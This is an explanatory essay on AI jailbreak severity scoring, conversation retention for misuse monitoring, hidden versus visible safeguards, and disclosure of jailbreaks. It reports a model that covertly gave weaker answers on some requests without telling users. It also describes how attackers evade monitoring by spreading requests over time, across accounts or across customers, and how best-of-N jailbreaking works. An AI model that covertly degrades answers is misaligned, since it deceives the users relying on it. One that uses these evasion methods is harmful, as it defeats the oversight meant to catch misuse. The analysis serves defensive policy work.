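Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is meant to help with that decision. It applies only to cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (no severity, or purely informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic also needs a consistent way to rank submissions because it invites researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-reporting service HackerOne.

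The level depends on four scores.

| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output that matches or speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | A model that does most of the work itself |
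| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Publication, or a technique that anyone could find |

The vendor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. The vendor can raise this level, for example if no quick repair exists or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the vendor stops scoring and assigns the jailbreak CJS-0.

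Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell would be rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. The same behaviour would have been much more serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw.

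The technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 would probably get a low score too, because weaker models produced the same results in Anthropic's tests. Officials who worried about what other people might do with the technique would have had to argue that the vendor should use its discretion to raise the level.

Because the scale compares a jailbreak with other available tools, one vendor's weak safeguards can lower the severity rating of another vendor's jailbreaks. If a competitor's model already gives attackers the same help, a new jailbreak adds nothing by this measure. Each vendor could then treat its own gap as minor while attackers still have the capability.

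The scale accounts for spread through its discoverability axis. A technique scores zero on this axis if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score once it is public. Posting a jailbreak can therefore make it more severe overnight, even if the prompt and the model stay the same. This gives the vendor a reason to finish its repair before the jailbreak becomes public, and it affects how researchers should publish their findings.

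A low score can also make a vendor too relaxed. A confidential report limits what the reporter reveals, but it doesn't stop anyone else from finding the same technique. Anvil independently used 63 percent of the strategy groups that people had used. Those groups are broad, so two attacks in the same group may differ in important details, but the overlap suggests that rediscovery is common. A vendor that receives a private report of a serious jailbreak should assume that an attacker may already have something similar.

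## Privacy, secrecy and what attackers learn from being blocked

A vendor that receives a private report of a serious jailbreak will want to check whether anyone has already used it. It can do this only if it has kept its customers' recent conversations, which many business customers don't allow. The vendor also has to decide how much to reveal when it blocks an attacker, and whether to tell other vendors and the public how the jailbreak works.

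### Why connecting requests means keeping them

Under a zero data retention agreement, a vendor deletes a customer's prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. Its classifiers can still check each request on arrival, but the vendor can't compare it with the customer's earlier requests.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to get one through. Suppose someone sends 300 variations in a week, each in a new session. The classifiers flag 290, and the other ten get harmful answers. The vendor can find those ten by searching for requests that resemble the 290, but only if it has kept the text its classifiers didn't flag.

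Vendors keep some flagged material. Anthropic stores the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, so it could at least count the 290 flags. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it may also keep the prompts and answers from a flagged session for up to two years, whatever the customer's arrangement. The vendor loses the conversations that no classifier flagged, and a successful new jailbreak is most likely to be among them.

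Deleting conversations also prevents a vendor from searching them later. If an outsider reports a technique, as Amazon did with Fable 5, a vendor that has kept its conversations can search them for earlier uses and estimate how far the technique has spread. Stolen API keys raise a similar problem, because a thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes these thefts as hard to detect without monitoring a customer's traffic for abnormal behaviour.

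OpenAI, which competes for the same customers, agrees about the problem. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists attackers who repeatedly probe the company's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

The vendor still has to decide how long to keep the text. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers and spreads the requests evenly over 100 days. A vendor that keeps conversations for 30 days has at most about 15 of those requests at once, and one that keeps them for a week has three or four. Keeping conversations longer gives the vendor more evidence, but it also leaves more private text for a thief to steal or a court to demand.

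### The 30-day rule for Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it stopped offering zero data retention for them. All prompts and answers had to be kept for 30 days, both on Anthropic's own service and on the cloud platforms that resell its models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to the four later Fable and Mythos models, up to version 5.2. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

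By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each time they do is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Many customers still couldn't accept the rule. A bank or law firm that lets a new company store its data may have to notify its own clients, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules about who handles sensitive material. Some professions also restrict who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic wouldn't be allowed to read them.

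Some customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, also objected because they had chosen Bedrock to keep their prompts inside Amazon's systems. To use Fable 5, they had to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that this ended Bedrock's neutrality and reduced it to a channel for passing data to Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic had signalled the rule would be standard from then on. When Anthropic suspended the models three days after release, InfoQ advised teams that had switched on data sharing to restore their earlier settings.

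Amazon has since changed its terms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon stores and processes the retained text itself and does not share it with the models' developers. This addresses the objection about where the data goes, but not the one about keeping it.

On August 19, OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's June rule. On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement system and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. The June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses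 and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The temporary exemption weakens Anthropic's claim that retention was necessary, because the company accepted several months without it. But Anthropic offered the exemption only to organisations it had approved, which are less likely than unknown accounts to be attackers. It also kept its real-time classifiers running and reserved the right to withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. On Bedrock, the exemption ends on December 31, 2026.

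Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes the narrower criticism that Anthropic argues it needs to store data for "a meaningful period of time" but does not explain why that period should be 30 days.

### Monitoring text that the vendor's staff cannot read

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, moves the stored text to the customer. Anthropic opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describe how it works:

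1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.
2. The customer's staff use Claude as usual, and Anthropic's classifiers still check each request in real time.
3. The system moves the prompts and answers to the customer's storage. After that, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
4. Automated software analyses the stored text for patterns across many requests, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs of a stolen key.
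5. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer can feed these reports into the security software it already uses.
6. The customer's security team reads the flagged conversations, decides whether the alarm is real and reports back to Anthropic.

On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so the text never leaves its systems.

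This resolves much of the conflict for a bank, because its own cleared staff can act as reviewers and Anthropic employees can't open its files. But somebody could still steal the data, and software still scans every conversation, so Anthropic's claim that the system gives customers "complete privacy", quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, is too strong.

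Customers also take on work. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations a day, the monitoring wrongly flags 0.01 percent of them, and an analyst needs three minutes to review each one. The company would spend half an hour a day on false alarms. At 0.1 percent, it would spend five hours. It also pays its cloud provider for storage and loses some features, such as submitting requests in large batches and using Anthropic's service for running agents.

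The system has a serious weakness in detecting new jailbreaks because Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations and the company doesn't use them to train its classifiers. If an attacker with a stolen key uses a new jailbreak, the software may detect the theft, but Anthropic learns the wording only if the customer shares it. A bank's security team, for example, has good reason to cancel the key but much less reason to work out whether the jailbreak is new, and it may not be allowed to share the conversation.

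Attackers may also benefit from spreading an attack across several customers. In its announcement, Anthropic describes monitoring across sessions and accounts but doesn't say whether the software can compare different customers' data. If it can't, 20 companies could each see a new prompt once without anyone noticing the pattern. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic also hasn't said how long a period the software analyses, which makes it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by working slowly.

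OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also analyses related requests automatically. Customers can keep the text themselves, and OpenAI is developing an option to store it for them under encryption keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity but none of the text. OpenAI can then act against the account, and the customer can investigate using its own records.

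| Arrangement | Location of the text | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the customer's cloud company | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer agrees |

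OpenAI's signal is useful if the customer itself is the attacker. A front company could ignore alerts about its own staff, but OpenAI would still know that something serious had happened. The disadvantage is that OpenAI may have to judge a customer by a category and a severity level. A wrongly accused customer can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations, so it may have to give up some privacy to clear its name.

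In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's central claim until the company published technical details. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, dates the start of the rollout to September 22. As the one exception to its promise, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material and has its staff review them, because US law requires the company to report such material.

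Customers without special agreements get less privacy. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms allowed it to keep API traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and Google kept Gemini API traffic for 55 days for the same purpose. Google also kept conversations from its consumer Gemini app for up to three years if human reviewers had read them.

Vendors can also make monitoring a condition of looser safeguards. On Bedrock, Anthropic opens its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals only to customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This condition is reasonable, because someone who steals a verified user's identity, or a verified user who turns malicious, could do more harm with fewer restrictions. But a small security firm that doesn't qualify for the monitoring can't join the program on Bedrock.

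### What European law requires

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, allows safety monitoring under certain conditions and sets no fixed number of days for it. It applies whenever a prompt contains information about an identifiable person, as many prompts from a hospital or bank would.

The law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. A vendor is normally a processor for its business customers. If it keeps prompts to protect its own service from misuse, it may become a controller for that purpose and would then need its own legal basis for keeping them.

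The most likely basis is a "legitimate interest" under Article 6. The vendor must have a genuine interest, such as preventing cyberattacks, must need the data to pursue it, and must weigh that interest against the rights of the people the data describes. Article 9 sets stricter conditions for health information and other sensitive categories.

Article 5 requires the vendor to use no more personal data than its purpose requires and to keep it no longer than necessary. Anthropic would therefore need a reason for keeping data for 30 days instead of ten. The new systems make the older rule harder to defend, because if a vendor can detect the same misuse while the customer holds the text, a regulator may ask why the vendor needs its own copy.

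Customers object to human review because strangers might read confidential material, but Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A permanent ban might have such an effect on someone who depends on the account to earn a living, and that person could then usually demand that a human reconsider it. A vendor that removes its staff from the process to protect privacy still needs a way to provide this review.

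The law also restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area, so the location of the data matters. A Bedrock customer can allow Amazon to process requests in other regions, and Amazon then stores the retained text in the region that processed it. A European company that chose this setting for speed might therefore have its prompts stored abroad. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), customers in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contract with the company's Irish subsidiary, but this alone does not determine where OpenAI stores their data.

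### What a block tells an attacker

When a vendor openly blocks a request, an honest user knows to rephrase it or look for help elsewhere, but an attacker learns that this wording failed and can try another.

Suppose an attacker has ten possible wordings, one of which works, and tries them in random order. Finding the one that works takes 5.5 attempts on average, or 5.5 minutes if each attempt takes a minute. If the vendor hides its blocks by giving plausible but deliberately poor answers, and the attacker needs two hours to judge each answer, the same search takes 11 hours on average.

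Anthropic used a hidden safeguard of this kind when it released Fable 5. It applied to requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the systems that train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model would answer these requests less effectively without telling the user. For requests about weapons or hacking, the model openly switches users to a less powerful one. Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page safety report.

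Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, which would be 30,000 conversations a day for a vendor that handles 100 million. Anthropic believed that enforcing the restriction through the model avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms of use.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access appalling and described Anthropic as anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about scientists who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

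Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of release and said it would make these safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

Such an increase has two likely causes. Visible blocks give attackers feedback, so the vendor may need to lower the blocking threshold so that fewer wordings get through. Users also start to notice mistakes they couldn't see when the safeguard was hidden, which would raise complaints even if the classifier stayed the same.

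A vendor that hides its safeguards loses those valuable complaints, because a user who gets a poor answer may blame the model or their own question and has no reason to report a false positive. Hiding the safeguards also creates uncertainty for people whose requests the classifier never flags. Even if 99.97 percent of answers are genuine, a researcher who gets a disappointing one can't tell whether it is among the other 0.03 percent.

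A hidden safeguard also works best when answers are hard to check, which is when it is most dangerous to honest users. An attacker who asks for malicious code can run it and quickly see that it fails. Instructions for a laboratory procedure are much harder to check, so a poor answer would delay an attacker for longer, but it could also ruin a legitimate scientist's experiment or injure someone. This is a strong reason to prefer visible blocks even for dangerous subjects.

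A vendor can tell a user that it has blocked a request without revealing the classifier's score or which words raised it. Anthropic showed its government testers these scores, but an attacker who can't see them can't tell how close a blocked prompt came to getting through.

### Acting later instead of blocking

A vendor can also hide its detection by letting Claude or ChatGPT respond normally while it flags the conversation, then acting against the account later. Anthropic runs its self-assessments this way.

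Suppose an attacker sends 40 requests on Monday, the vendor's monitoring flags 15 of them, and the vendor bans the account on Tuesday. The attacker doesn't know which requests led to the ban, or whether the vendor instead noticed a suspicious payment or a link to another banned account. If the vendor had blocked the 15 requests immediately, the attacker would have known which ones to change.

| Response | What the attacker learns | What happens to an honest user flagged by mistake |
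|---|---|---|
| Visible block | This wording failed | Loses the answer but knows it |
| Hidden weakening | Little, unless the answer is easy to test | May rely on a poor answer |
| Silent flag and later action | Something in recent activity led to the ban | Gets the answer but may lose the account |

The disadvantage of delayed action is that the attacker gets real answers until the vendor acts. Someone who needs a single malicious script may already have it by then. If a project needs 50 answers and the attacker can collect five a day, a ban after two days leaves the attacker with ten. To finish, the attacker would need five accounts in total, and each one gives the vendor more evidence. Delayed action therefore works much better against long projects than against requests where one answer does serious harm.

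Waiting can also let a prompt spread. If the number of people using it doubles every day, a three-day delay means eight times as many users. An immediate block may slow this growth, but the author also learns from it that a new version is needed. A vendor could block the most dangerous payloads at once and only monitor the others while it studies the wrapping that all the payloads share.

Delayed action depends on stored text, so the decision about when to act is tied to the dispute over retaining conversations. A vendor that deletes each conversation immediately can still act on its classifiers' results, but it has little evidence to confirm a suspicion or correct a mistaken ban. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer has that evidence and may have to take much of the action itself.

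### Keeping a jailbreak secret or publishing it

Software companies have faced a similar choice for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. Users get a fix before most attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline discourages the company from ignoring the report.

Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way because one prompt may work on several vendors' models. Suppose four vendors need 5, 10, 30 and 60 days to repair the same weakness. If the researcher publishes after the first repair, attackers can use the prompt on the other three models. If the researcher waits for all four, the public learns nothing for two months. No waiting period is long enough to protect copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, because nobody can repair them.

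Keeping a jailbreak technique secret also protects people less over time, because someone else may find it. If the chance of this were 2 percent each day, the chance that someone had found it would be 45 percent after 30 days and 84 percent after 90. The real rate is unknown and surely varies between techniques.

Publication helps defenders. Piet and colleagues and Shen and colleagues relied on jailbreak prompts that users had shared openly. Without public examples, only vendors could do such research, and outsiders would have to trust their results. Smaller vendors also learn about attacks that they don't have the staff to find themselves.

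Publishing a jailbreak's exact text helps attackers immediately, and most readers don't need it. A researcher can publish the general strategy, its success rate and the models it affects, and send the text only to vendors. *Rapid Response* found that one example was enough to train a classifier against most similar attacks, so private sharing could provide much of the defensive benefit. Independent researchers still couldn't reproduce the result, which is a serious loss if the vendor disputes the jailbreak's severity.

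Vendors already share some information, such as OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the political posts from Kenya. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could help them agree on which jailbreaks to report urgently. But it doesn't oblige any of them to report, and a vendor may hesitate to tell competitors about a weakness in its product.

Bounties tend to favour secrecy. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for its ChatGPT agent placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Participants therefore can't publish a jailbreak that the company hasn't fixed. If the agreement has no end date, they also can't disclose that the company failed to fix it.

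Vendors also withhold information about their defences. Anthropic redacted its 2025 report on safeguards against weapons misuse before publishing it, removing company secrets, preliminary analyses and details that could help attackers. Some of this is clearly justified, since a list of known weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker. However, readers can't tell whether a given omission protects the public or the company.

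Outside assessors can reduce this problem by seeing the confidential material and publishing a judgment. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations that study AI systems (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for the work, including periods for publication and responsible disclosure and a process for resolving disputes. Invited assessors still depend on the vendor for access, so they can't fully replace researchers who work without its permission.

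To test a safeguard, those researchers may have to send hundreds of variations of a prompt, which Anthropic gives as an example of an attack. A vendor that detects this could close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that vendors promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They also asked vendors to protect these researchers from losing their accounts, since a promise not to sue does little to help someone who can no longer use the model.

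*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the idea by proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of problems, and a shared system for passing each report to every vendor it might affect. The shared system would suit jailbreaks well, because a researcher often can't test a prompt on every model. It would also hold a large collection of working attacks, so attackers would have a strong reason to break into it.

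Legal protection would be easiest to give to researchers who register before they start. A vendor could then recognise their accounts and leave them open while it studied their findings. Anonymous hobbyists, who wrote many of the publicly circulated jailbreak prompts, would be less likely to register. But if a vendor also protected anyone who claimed afterwards to have been doing research, attackers could make the same claim.
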